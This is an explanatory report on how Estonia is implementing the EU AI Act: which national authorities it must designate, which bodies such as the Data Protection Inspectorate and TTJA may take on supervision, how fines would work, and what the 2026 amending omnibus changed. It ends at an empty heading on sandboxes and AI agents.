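# Estonia's implementation of the EU AI Act and national AI supervision

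## What does the AI Act require Estonia to set up, and by when?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. It imposes duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use such a system in their work. A ministry or a city government can be either. National authorities do much of the enforcement, and each member state had to name its own by 2 August 2025. Estonia missed that deadline. In April 2026 the list of national contact points in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still had a dash beside Estonia and 18 other countries, but had entries for Latvia and Lithuania.

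### Why a directly applicable law still needs an Estonian one

As an EU regulation, the AI Act binds companies and public bodies in every member state without national parliaments having to copy it into domestic law. For example, an Estonian firm that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to comply with the Act's requirements from the day they start to apply, even if the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, has passed no law on the subject. But the Act doesn't name an Estonian agency to supervise compliance. Under one of its recitals (artificialintelligenceact.eu), each state may choose any kind of public body that suits its own administration.

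Each member state must also write its own penalty rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, kept this duty when it amended the Act in July 2026. Estonia therefore needs a domestic implementing law that names the authorities, gives them powers and sets the penalties. Until it has one, the Act's duties exist, but Estonian bodies can enforce them only with whatever powers they already hold under other laws.

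### What falls under the Act

The rules get stricter as the possible harm grows, and the strictest are outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. For instance, a call centre may not use software to infer from employees' voices whether they are bored or angry.

High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet strict requirements, for example on training data, technical documentation and risk management. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III to the Act lists such uses, including sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that is covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. This applies if the product law requires an assessment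 by an outside body. The omnibus slightly narrowed this second category. An AI feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Transparency duties are lighter and affect far more people. A chatbot on a shop's website must tell customers they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Many such products are built on general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most other software, such as spam filters, has no specific product requirements.

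One product can fall into several categories. If an Estonian start-up built a recruitment chatbot on Gemini, the chatbot would be high-risk because it sorts applicants. It would also have to tell them that it is a machine, and it would run on a model that the European Commission supervises.

### The authorities and their powers

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026. A single body may do both jobs if it stays independent and impartial.

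The market surveillance authority investigates AI systems, and any person or firm may send it a complaint. It can order a maker to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, and it can impose penalties. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers of high-risk systems must also give it full access to their documentation and to the data sets used to train and test the system. To get the source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits of the other material or found them insufficient.

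Some high-risk AI systems need approval from an outside testing organisation, or certifier, before sale. A notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors these certifiers, according to the legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 70*. The omnibus gives Estonia a partial fallback. An authority that already approves certifiers under EU product law, such as the law on medical devices, also handles their AI Act applications wherever the product law provides for a single application, unless Estonia designates another authority. Certifiers already approved under product law may assess AI systems in the meantime, on certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

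If Estonia appoints several market surveillance authorities, one of them must also serve as its single point of contact for the Commission, the public and other states.

Fundamental rights authorities, by contrast, are existing bodies that enforce EU law on matters such as non-discrimination. Each member state had to publish a list of them by 2 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Article 77* page. The article lets them obtain documents and, if those are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed the law, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. It does not let them order a system off the market.

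The omnibus changed how fundamental rights authorities get those documents. Under the original wording, they could demand the papers on a high-risk system directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they must ask the market surveillance authority, which gets the papers from the company if necessary. This matters for a country in Estonia's position because, without a market surveillance authority, nobody can receive the request. The omnibus left intact any power fundamental rights authorities have under other laws to question companies directly, so for now those laws are more useful in Estonia than Article 77.

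Article 70 requires Estonia not only to name the bodies but also to give them enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. Every two years, Estonia must report to the Commission on whether the bodies have enough money and staff. A small administration may well find these requirements harder to meet than naming the bodies.

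### Where Estonia's choice is limited

Estonia has less freedom to choose which public body supervises high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices or toys, Article 74(3) makes the authority that already supervises the product the default choice. Estonia may choose another "in appropriate circumstances", as long as it ensures coordination with the product regulator. This rule no longer covers machinery, because the omnibus moved it to the part of Annex I where the sector's own law governs and only a few articles of the AI Act apply.

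Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor by default oversees AI used by banks and other regulated financial institutions, but only if the AI is directly connected with the financial service. It would oversee a bank's credit-scoring system, for example, but presumably not the bank's CV-sorting tool, since hiring staff is not a financial service. Here too Estonia may depart from the default if it ensures coordination.

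Article 74(8) is stricter and has no "appropriate circumstances" exception. It covers high-risk AI used for law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or another body that the state designates under the conditions EU law sets for the data protection supervisors of the police. It must not interfere with the courts' judicial work.

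The Act names no default authority for recruitment, schools, access to public benefits, chatbots, deepfakes or the prohibited practices. Estonia has to choose the authority itself in these cases, which are the ones an ordinary Estonian is most likely to encounter. If it follows every default elsewhere, it will have several authorities that need to coordinate.

### What the AI Office supervises instead

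The European Commission alone supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office is also the sole supervisor of some finished AI systems, and the omnibus expanded this role. The office now supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The omnibus added AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

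The AI Office generally supervises AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, but national authorities are responsible for those used in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same group. If an advertising agency in Tallinn used one of Google's own AI tools to make a deepfake and published it without a label, the agency would answer to the Estonian authority, while the AI Office would supervise Google as the tool's provider.

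According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), published on 3 August, national authorities enforce the prohibitions and transparency rules for all AI systems except those overseen by the AI Office and those used by EU institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the systems EU institutions use. Estonia therefore does not supervise EU agencies based in Tallinn under the Act, such as eu-LISA, which runs the Union's border and police databases.

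Estonia must still appoint its national authorities. They must help the AI Office with inspections on their territory, with police support where appropriate if a company obstructs an inspection, and must assist when a case involves a public authority's data. A market surveillance authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can also send it a reasoned request through the single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to tell the contact point whether it will act. Estonia cannot use this procedure until it names the bodies that operate it, but individuals and companies can still complain through the AI Office's own tool.

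### The timetable after the AI omnibus

The dates below combine the amended Act with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply | What the Estonian state owes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | | A public list of fundamental rights authorities |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff | |
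| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; the chapters on governance and penalties | Authorities, a single point of contact, penalty rules and a first report on resources |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties | Enforcement of the prohibitions, transparency and literacy rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generators already on the market before August 2026 | Enforcement of both |
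| 2 August 2027 | | At least one working regulatory sandbox; a second report on resources |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Supervision of those systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products | Supervision of those systems |

Article 74, which contains the market surveillance powers, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. The first prohibitions had therefore applied to companies for 18 months before enforcement began.

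The omnibus's main change is to delay the high-risk rules, by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for products. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III uses would have begun to apply.

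The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Most of the standards are still unpublished. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, as the European Parliament reports. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the remaining standards are published.

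If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to that system, and to further copies of the same model, only after a significant change to its design. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including Estonian agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The postponement, which states without authorities helped to bring about, gives firms more time but does not extend the states' own deadline. It delays the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set the requirements for them. The section on notifying authorities and the chapters on governance and penalties were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission may open a formal infringement procedure against any state that has failed to designate a market surveillance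 authority.

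## Which Estonian bodies can supervise AI now, and which may be given the task?

In early December 2026 no Estonian body could enforce the AI Act, but some could act against harmful AI systems under older laws. The Data Protection Inspectorate (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, AKI) was the best placed to do so, because most AI systems that affect people process data about them. AKI is also the obvious candidate to supervise police and border AI under the Act. The Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, TTJA) is the most likely candidate for everyday uses such as chatbots and recruitment. Both are inferences from the Act and the two bodies' existing work, not announced decisions.

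### The formal status

The best evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointment of AI Act authorities in all member states. On 17 June 2026 it classed Estonia as "unclear", its lowest grade, because Estonia had appointed neither a market surveillance authority nor a notifying authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Greece had the same grade. Nine states had appointed both kinds of authority, and the other twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities.

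Some other member states that were running late had taken more visible steps than Estonia. Belgium's coalition agreement pointed to the telecoms regulator, Austria had an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and Greece expected a draft law that month. For Estonia, the institute could report only which ministry had attended a September 2024 meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act.

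The tracker is better evidence than the dash beside Estonia in the European Commission's list of contact points. In April 2026 the list also had dashes beside Denmark and Finland, although both already had laws in force that named their authorities, so a dash may mean only that nobody has updated the entry. AKI's correspondence also supports the tracker. An AKI adviser wrote to the Polish organisation GDPR.PL on 17 February 2026 that Estonia had not yet enacted the implementing law (Nigul, 2026, *Answer to request*). No later appointment had come to light by early December.

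Estonia has designated its fundamental rights authorities, as have all other member states. The Future of Life Institute found three Estonian bodies in the Commission's consolidated list, but its tracker doesn't include their names. Latvia listed its ombudsman and Hungary its data protection authority. Judging by those choices, Estonia's data protection authority (AKI), its ombudsman (the Chancellor of Justice) and its Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner would all qualify, though the three on the list may be others. The designation is of little use to the listed bodies until Estonia has a market surveillance authority to handle their requests for documents.

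### The Ministry's role

The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (Justiits- ja Digiministeerium, hereafter the Ministry) coordinates Estonia's preparations. It took over this work from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, which still represented Estonia on the AI Board in September 2024. By June 2025 the Ministry's AI and data division was handling it.

That month the European Commission sent all member states a reminder, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the letter, dated 25 June, Director-General Roberto Viola asked each state to explain which AI systems each authority would supervise, which national provisions gave it its powers, and whether it had enough money and staff. For notifying authorities, the state also had to show that the people who approve a certifier are not the people who assessed it. A state without a law had to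 list the remaining steps and give an expected adoption date. The Ministry registered the letter on 26 June, five weeks before the deadline, and assigned it to Ott Velsberg of the AI and data division.

The Ministry was still handling AI regulation in 2026. In a February letter, AKI referred questions about the coming law to the Ministry, and in June the Ministry asked for comments on the guidelines for high-risk AI systems.

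Since then, work on AI seems to have spread across two ministries. On 12 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill, presented by the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, on an agent code, a proposed identifier that links an AI agent to the person it acts for (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Later that month the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs rated the most popular AI apps and warned public bodies, companies and residents not to use three of them, according to the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости (*Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку*, 2026). It put Bürokratt, the state's own network of chatbots, on the yellow list. Neither event concerns the AI Act directly, so the justice ministry probably still leads on the implementing law.

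The Ministry could in theory supervise AI itself, since Hungary has made a minister its market surveillance authority. But the Ministry also uses AI. For instance, it has used text-analysis software to remove personal data from nearly 80,000 court decisions. It would therefore have to supervise its own projects, and the Act requires supervisors to be independent and impartial.

### AKI

Until Estonia has an implementing law, data protection law fills part of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not an AI system processes them. Estonia's Personal Data Protection Act supplements it and has separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Section 21 of that act bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have adverse legal effects on people or otherwise significantly affect them, according to *Estonia* (2026),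 an overview of AI in criminal justice from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government.

AKI (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon) enforces these rules, and its yearbook, *2025 Aastaraamat*, gives examples of how far its powers go. In 2025 AKI investigated an information portal that republished personal data from public sources. The portal stopped offering a function for tracking individuals, ended its automated media monitoring and changed how it displayed reputation and credit scores. That autumn AKI fined the company Allium UPI €3 million for poor security, after attackers copied the data of more than 750,000 people from the Apotheka pharmacy chain's loyalty scheme.

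AKI can also investigate the state. It proposed that the Ministry end the indefinite display of former board members' personal data in the business register, and the Ministry agreed. AKI did not have to establish whether the software counted as AI in any of these cases, so the same powers would cover an AI system that scored creditworthiness, as long as the complaint was about personal data.

AKI has also advised schools on AI. At the start of the 2025/26 school year, it sent schools across Estonia a circular that covered adopting AI tools, and held a public webinar about it. AKI recommends that schools check every new tool against data protection and security requirements and decide which data staff and pupils may enter. People have a legal right to have their data erased, but AKI is unsure whether an AI system can "forget" what somebody has typed into it.

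AKI's strongest claim under the AI Act is to supervise the police, border and justice systems that Article 74(8) reserves for a data protection authority or an equivalent body. The European Commission asked each member state to identify the national provisions that satisfy this rule. Estonia could designate an equivalent body instead of AKI, but the same police systems would then have two supervisors, because AKI already oversees their use of data.

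The Blavatnik School of Government describes several systems that illustrate what supervision would involve. In 2017 and 2018 the police tried cameras with facial recognition, which failed to identify anyone on their watchlists. They used the technology again in a defined area when Ukraine's president visited in January 2024. Courts use a program called Salme to transcribe hearings, with a reported accuracy of about 92%, and another called Krat to remove personal data from judgments. These two are probably not high-risk, because the Act exempts purely ancillary tasks. But under the courts' development plan for 2024–2030, AI would also analyse evidence and help draft decisions, which is much closer to a judge's own work.

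It is less clear whether AKI has the capacity. By its own account, it is probably one of the smallest supervisory authorities in Estonia, and in 2025 it received a record number of complaints. In the yearbook's foreword, Director General Pille Lehis compares the EU's new digital laws, including the AI Act, to a tsunami, and writes that they bring AKI new roles at a time of budget cuts. Lehis also complains that AKI receives many disputes that have little to do with data protection, such as neighbours' quarrels over cameras.

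AKI has nevertheless begun to prepare. It assigned four officials, by an order of 4 December 2025, to work full time on implementing both the AI Act and the Data Governance Act, an EU law on sharing and reusing data. The EU co-funds this work. The assignment suggests AKI expects a role, but an internal order cannot give it powers under the AI Act.

### TTJA

The argument for giving TTJA the task is that it already supervises a wide range of areas. It checks the safety of products such as toys and electrical goods, enforces consumer law and supervises the accessibility of products and services for disabled people. It is also Estonia's Digital Services Coordinator, the national supervisor of online intermediaries under the Digital Services Act.

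The AI Act takes its enforcement method from EU product law, under which authorities inspect goods and order dangerous ones off the market. TTJA already knows these procedures. Its consumer work also overlaps with the Act's transparency duties. For example, a web shop that passes off a chatbot as a human adviser may also be misleading customers under consumer law.

Nearby countries have mostly built on regulators of this kind, as the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026:

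| Country | Stage | Market surveillance | Single point of contact | Notifying authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Law in force since August 2025 | Digital government agency, data protection authority and court administration | Digital government agency | Digital government agency |
| Finland | Law in force since January 2026 | Several existing authorities | Transport and communications agency | Four bodies, including the medicines agency |
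| Latvia | Recommendations in a ministry report | 12 to 14 authorities | Consumer protection authority | Economy ministry |
| Lithuania | Authorities appointed | Communications regulator | Communications regulator | Innovation agency |

TTJA regulates both consumer protection and communications, so it does much of the same work as the contact points in Finland, Latvia and Lithuania combined. TTJA and AKI could share the task as in Denmark, where a general authority coordinates and the data protection authority works alongside it.

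However, TTJA is already busy with the Digital Services Act. TTJA (2026) planned to focus its supervision under that act that year on intermediaries operating in Estonia. After looking into providers that had failed to submit transparency reports, it concluded that the most important task was to make Estonian providers aware of their duties. It was also working with its Belgian counterpart on concerns about the messaging service Telegram. If local firms still need to learn the basics of the Digital Services Act, they will presumably need at least as much help with the AI Act.

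In 2027 TTJA will also start to build a nuclear regulator, for which the government has allocated €2.2 million, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia allocates 2.2 million euros to build nuclear regulator* (2026). TTJA plans to hire 13 specialists at first and reach about 40 staff over four years, although nobody is currently building a nuclear power plant in Estonia. The nuclear team will start with more than three times as many people as AKI has assigned to the AI Act and the Data Governance Act together. The new task may leave TTJA's managers less time for AI, but it also shows that the government can fund a new supervisor despite the cuts.

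### Financial, medical device and accreditation bodies

The Act's default rules would add two more supervisors, the Financial Supervision and Resolution Authority (Finantsinspektsioon) for financial services and the State Agency of Medicines (Ravimiamet) for medical devices. The default supervisor for toys is TTJA. If Estonia departs from these defaults, it must justify doing so to the Commission.

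The notifying authority needs different skills because it assesses certifiers rather than AI systems. Estonia may delegate the assessment and monitoring of certifiers to its national accreditation body, the Estonian Centre for Standardisation and Accreditation (Eesti Standardimis- ja Akrediteerimiskeskus). Hungary went further and made its accreditation authority the notifying authority.

This gap affects fewer people than the missing market surveillance authority, because only some biometric systems and Annex I products need an outside certifier. But an Estonian laboratory that wants to certify biometric AI has no national authority to apply to. If other countries approve their laboratories first, Estonian developers may have to go abroad for certification.

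### An employer that monitors its staff's emotions

Suppose a warehouse company in Tartu installs cameras with software that infers from workers' faces whether they are bored, annoyed or content, and sends the results to shift managers. The AI Act has banned this since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A worker can complain to AKI, which would handle the complaint as a data protection case.

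Andmekaitse Inspektsioon (AKI) has experience with this kind of dispute and reports that it received many complaints about workplace surveillance in 2025. In one case, someone watched a worker through a camera and gave spoken orders remotely to improve the worker's technique and end rest breaks. Many people complain only after leaving the job because they are afraid to raise the matter with their employer.

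AKI would first ask the warehouse company for its legal basis. Employers usually rely on a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against their workers' privacy in a written analysis before they switch the equipment on. Protecting property or ensuring safety may qualify, but in AKI's view, the mere wish to check whether people are working does not outweigh their right to a workplace free of surveillance. AKI does not accept legitimate interest as a basis for processing biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images. To use such data, the company would need each worker's free consent and would have to offer an alternative to anyone who refused.

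The company might answer that its software recognises moods, not individuals. This could matter because the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when they are used to identify a person uniquely. AKI would then have to weigh the company's interests against the workers'. It would probably still win, but it would have to argue about what the cameras record, who sees the results and why the company needs them. The AI Act's ban requires no such weighing and applies even if a worker consents.

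If AKI finds a breach of data protection law, it can order the company to stop the processing and delete the data, so the worker may get the software switched off. AKI can also open a misdemeanour procedure, which may end in a fine.

But no Estonian supervisor can penalise the warehouse company for breaking the AI Act's ban, or use the Act to demand the software maker's technical documentation or order the product off the Estonian market. AKI's order would bind only the warehouse company, so the maker could sell the same software to another employer and AKI would have to start a new case. There are two partial ways round this. If the maker also developed the underlying AI model, the AI Office in Brussels could act against the maker, though not against the warehouse company. If the maker also sells the software in Lithuania, the Lithuanian regulator could investigate it there and would have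 to tell the other member states about any measure it took. Estonia would receive that warning, but no Estonian authority could act on it under the AI Act.

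## What must Estonia's implementing law settle, and why is it late?

The implementing law has to name the authorities, give them powers of investigation and set the fines, for which the AI Act fixes only upper limits. In early December 2026 the law was 16 months late, and no bill was publicly known. The delay is partly understandable, because EU lawmakers were still rewriting the Act until July 2026. But Denmark and Finland legislated without waiting for them, and Estonia has been late with other EU digital laws too.

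### What the law has to contain

The European Commission's June 2025 letter to member states comes close to specifying what an implementing law must settle, because a state can answer most of the letter's questions only by citing a provision of national law.

One such question is where the market surveillance authority gets its powers. Article 14 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020) lists the minimum powers, which include demanding documents, inspecting premises unannounced and buying samples under a false name. Each member state decides whether its inspectors may use these powers directly or need a court's permission. TTJA already inspects products, so it would be familiar with this kind of work. AKI works under data protection law and would probably have to learn some of these methods.

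The law also has to make the supervisor independent. Estonia already made the case for TTJA's independence in the bill that made it the national supervisor under the Digital Services Act. Mere and Koppel (2023), two economy ministry officials, pointed out in the bill's explanatory memorandum, *Infoühiskonna teenuse seaduse, autoriõiguse seaduse ja maksukorralduse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, that TTJA was created by an act of parliament, not by a government decision. A minister may oversee how the agency is run, but not its supervisory acts or its decisions to use coercion. TTJA also has its own published budget. The same reasoning would probably satisfy the AI Act's general requirement of independence. It is not enough for police and border AI, for which Article 74(8) sets a stricter requirement.

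The implementing law would also have to settle how much discretion AKI has over complaints. Under the Digital Services Act bill, TTJA must examine every complaint but can decide whether to step in based on its own risk assessment and priorities. An overloaded AKI would need at least as much discretion. The government seems to agree, as it proposed in February 2026 that data protection authorities be allowed to leave low-priority complaints unexamined. That proposal concerned the GDPR, however, so it would not settle the question for the AI Act.

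### How large the fines can be

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings. For most companies, the limit is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, which makes an enormous difference:

| Breach | Ceiling for a large company | Ceiling for a small firm with €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited AI system | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €700,000 |
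| Breaking most other duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €300,000 |
| Giving authorities or certifiers incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100,000 |

These are maximums. The authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and what the company did to limit the harm.

In most EU countries a regulator can impose such a fine by an ordinary administrative decision, but Estonian law has no administrative fines of this kind. The authority must instead open a misdemeanour procedure, which is closer to a criminal case. It has to prove an offence, and the company can challenge the fine in a county court. If the authority also orders the company to change its product, the company challenges that order in an administrative court, so one AI system could lead to two court cases.

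EU law accepts this arrangement. Recital 151 of the GDPR names Estonia and allows its supervisory authority to impose fines in a misdemeanour procedure, as long as they have the same effect as administrative fines elsewhere. Article 99(9) of the AI Act has a similar rule for any state whose legal system requires courts or other bodies to impose the fines.

Estonia's Penal Code normally limits a company's misdemeanour fine to €400,000, so the implementing law must set higher maximums of its own. Data protection law already does this, which is why AKI could impose a €3 million misdemeanour fine on Allium UPI in 2025. Without higher maximums, Estonia could not impose the full €700,000 on the small firm in the table or €35 million on a large one.

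The authority also needs to know a company's turnover to calculate a percentage-based penalty. The Digital Services Act bill changed the Taxation Act so that TTJA could get the figures from the Tax and Customs Board. An AI law will presumably need the same provision.

### Penalty payments and public bodies

Estonian authorities can also impose a penalty payment (*sunniraha*), which is meant to compel compliance rather than to punish. The authority orders a company to do something by a certain date and warns that the company will have to pay if it does not. The authority can repeat this until the company complies, and it doesn't have to prove an offence first. Mere and Koppel describe a bill that specified both penalty payments and fines, and the AI Act calls for both.

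A penalty payment would put pressure on the Tartu warehouse company to switch off the software that monitors its workers' emotions, while a misdemeanour fine would punish the company for having used it. If the software's maker refused to hand over the technical documentation, a penalty payment would be more useful, because a fine alone would not make the maker hand it over.

The AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies, and Estonia's Penal Code exempts the state and municipalities from the liability it imposes on companies. Unless the implementing law provides for such fines, a city government that used a banned system could be ordered to stop but would pay no fine. This gap matters because Estonia's courts, police and ministries all use AI.

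A later law also cannot penalise earlier violations, because Estonia's constitution doesn't allow anyone to be punished for an act that was not an offence when they committed it. If a company used a prohibited system in 2025 and stopped before the law took effect, Estonia could never fine it under the AI Act. A company that carried on would be liable only for its use after that date.

### What has happened since June 2025

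The European Commission asked any state without a law by August 2025 to report its progress and any legislative, administrative or political circumstances that might affect the adoption date. No Estonian reply has been found.

In December 2025 the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL), an industry group, wrote to the Ministry about the planned omnibus. Its letter, *Arvamus EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamispaketi kohta* (2025), noted that Estonia had long been preparing domestic acts for the AI Act, the Data Governance Act and the Data Act. ITL asked whether firms would now have to wait even longer, or whether Estonia could finish the work and clarify which authorities were responsible and what penalties applied.

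The government's February 2026 memorandum on the omnibus still treated the implementing law as a future task. This doesn't necessarily contradict ITL, since officials may have done preparatory work without starting a formal bill.

Estonian ministries normally publish a statement of legislative intent before drafting a law, but the lack of one here proves little. The law-making rules allow an exemption for EU legislation, and Mere and Koppel relied on it for the Digital Services Act because the Commission had already assessed that act's effects. The Ministry could probably do the same and go straight to a bill, which would need only a simple majority in parliament.

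Time is a bigger problem. The next regular parliamentary election is due in March 2027, and bills the outgoing Riigikogu has not finished will lapse. A bill introduced in December 2026 would have about three months to pass before it had to be reintroduced.

### What Estonia wanted from the omnibus

Estonia took detailed positions on the EU's amendments while its own law made no visible progress. The cabinet approved these positions on 12 February 2026, and the Government Office sent them to parliament (Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026)). The table compares the main positions with the final text and adds Estonia's June position on machinery.

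| Estonia's position | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules, but set fixed dates | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes |
| Limit the AI Office to cross-border and systemic risks | The AI Office supervises whole categories of AI systems, with exceptions | Mostly not |
| Make fundamental rights authorities work with market surveillance authorities, but keep their powers | Document requests go through the market surveillance authority; powers under other laws remain | Yes |
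| Extend relief for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones | Extended | Yes |
| Allow sensitive data for correcting bias in AI only with safeguards and a justified need | Both conditions apply | Largely |
| Keep machinery fully under the AI Act | Machinery moved to the sector's own law | No |

The Commission originally proposed flexible dates that would depend on its own decision that standards and other support were ready. ITL objected that firms would not know when their duties began, and that six months' notice after such a decision was clearly too short. Like ITL, the government wanted predictability, but it also wanted public bodies and companies to have enough time to adapt once the standards existed, which fixed dates cannot guarantee.

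Estonia accepted central supervision by the AI Office only where a member state's own powers and capacity were not enough. According to Riigikantselei, the office should not duplicate national supervision or obstruct it where a state could reasonably do the job itself. The final text has no such general limit. Its exceptions preserve part of what Estonia wanted, but the AI Office supervises a chatbot whose maker also developed the model, even if the problem is confined to Estonia.

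The Ministry nevertheless presented this as a success. *Eesti seisukohad Euroopa Liidu telekommunikatsiooni ministrite nõukogu kohtumisel 9. juunil 2026* (Kaljumäe, Krause and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum for an EU ministers' meeting, lists the transfer of supervision to the AI Office among Estonia's important results but does not mention the limit Estonia had asked for. That is a generous reading of the outcome, although Estonia was defending a national role that none of its authorities could yet perform.

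Estonia's clearest defeat was on machinery. During the negotiations, the European Parliament argued that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped. Estonia feared that separate rules for each sector would weaken the AI Act as a general law, endanger common technical standards and cause further delays. Kaljumäe and colleagues explain that Estonia still supported the compromise because the changes as a whole were important and urgent. The cabinet approved this position on 4 June, and Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad Euroopa Liidu transpordi, telekommunikatsiooni ja energeetika nõukogu (telekommunikatsiooniministrite)* (2026) repeats the reservation about machinery.

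The machinery rules will keep changing after the omnibus. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on how the AI Act fits with sector laws. It must also add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation with effect from 2 August 2028. Waiting for every detail to be settled would take Estonia almost two more years.

### Two earlier EU laws

Estonia also implemented the Digital Services Act late, but only by a few months. That act applied in full from 17 February 2024, and the Estonian law took effect on 1 July, less than seven months after the date of Mere and Koppel's memorandum, 11 December 2023. The bill had three sections. It made one agency responsible for everything, changed as little as possible and did not copy out the EU regulation.

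An AI law would be harder to write. TTJA was already supervising parts of the Information Society Services Act, so the drafters had an obvious authority to name and an obvious law to amend. Estonia has no equally obvious law to amend for the AI Act, and the Act's special rules for police, financial and medical AI make it difficult to appoint a single supervisor. The Ministry could still copy the basic method of naming the bodies, adding the missing powers and fines, and leaving the rest to the EU text.

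Estonia's delay in implementing the Data Governance Act is a more worrying precedent. The act has applied since September 2023, but AKI reported in 2025 that Estonia still had not designated an authority for it and that AKI itself was short of staff. Estonia had no omnibus to wait for in 2023, which suggests that the delay to the AI law has at least some domestic causes, such as a lack of people and money or the low priority of this kind of legislation.

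### Was it worth waiting for the omnibus?

Estonia had a reasonable case for waiting. If it had passed a detailed law in 2025, it would probably have had to amend parts of it a year later to match the omnibus. The high-risk rules, which will create much of the supervisors' work, also do not yet apply.

But the basic contents of the law hardly depended on the omnibus, which kept the duties to name authorities and set penalties. Denmark and Finland had laws in force before the EU agreed on the amendments, and Lithuania's has been in force since 1 December 2026. Estonia could have passed a short law first and corrected it later. The argument for waiting ended when the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

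The delay harms people affected by prohibited or undisclosed AI systems and, less visibly, companies. ITL reported that firms were afraid to develop or use high-risk systems because they were unsure when a product would count as high-risk, or when a supervisor might decide that it did. Missing EU standards and guidelines caused much of this uncertainty, and an Estonian law would not have removed it, but a national authority could at least have answered firms' questions.

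ITL, which speaks for companies that the new authorities would supervise, has since asked for that kind of help. In a position paper of 20 March, ITL (2026) called for consistent interpretations, guidance, self-assessment tools and advice from the state, and wanted Estonia's application of the AI Act to be among the most practical and business-friendly in Europe. It did not criticise the lack of an implementing law, perhaps because these companies have less reason to want fines than advice. Still, companies can rely more safely on advice from the body that will later inspect them.

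The Commission does not appear to have opened an infringement procedure against Estonia over the AI Act so far. It may be reluctant to single out one country when most member states were late too. It was quicker with the Digital Services Act. In April 2024, two months after that act began to apply in full, the Commission opened a case against Estonia for failing to designate a supervisor, and the Estonian law followed in July.

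## What is Estonia planning for AI sandboxes and AI agents?

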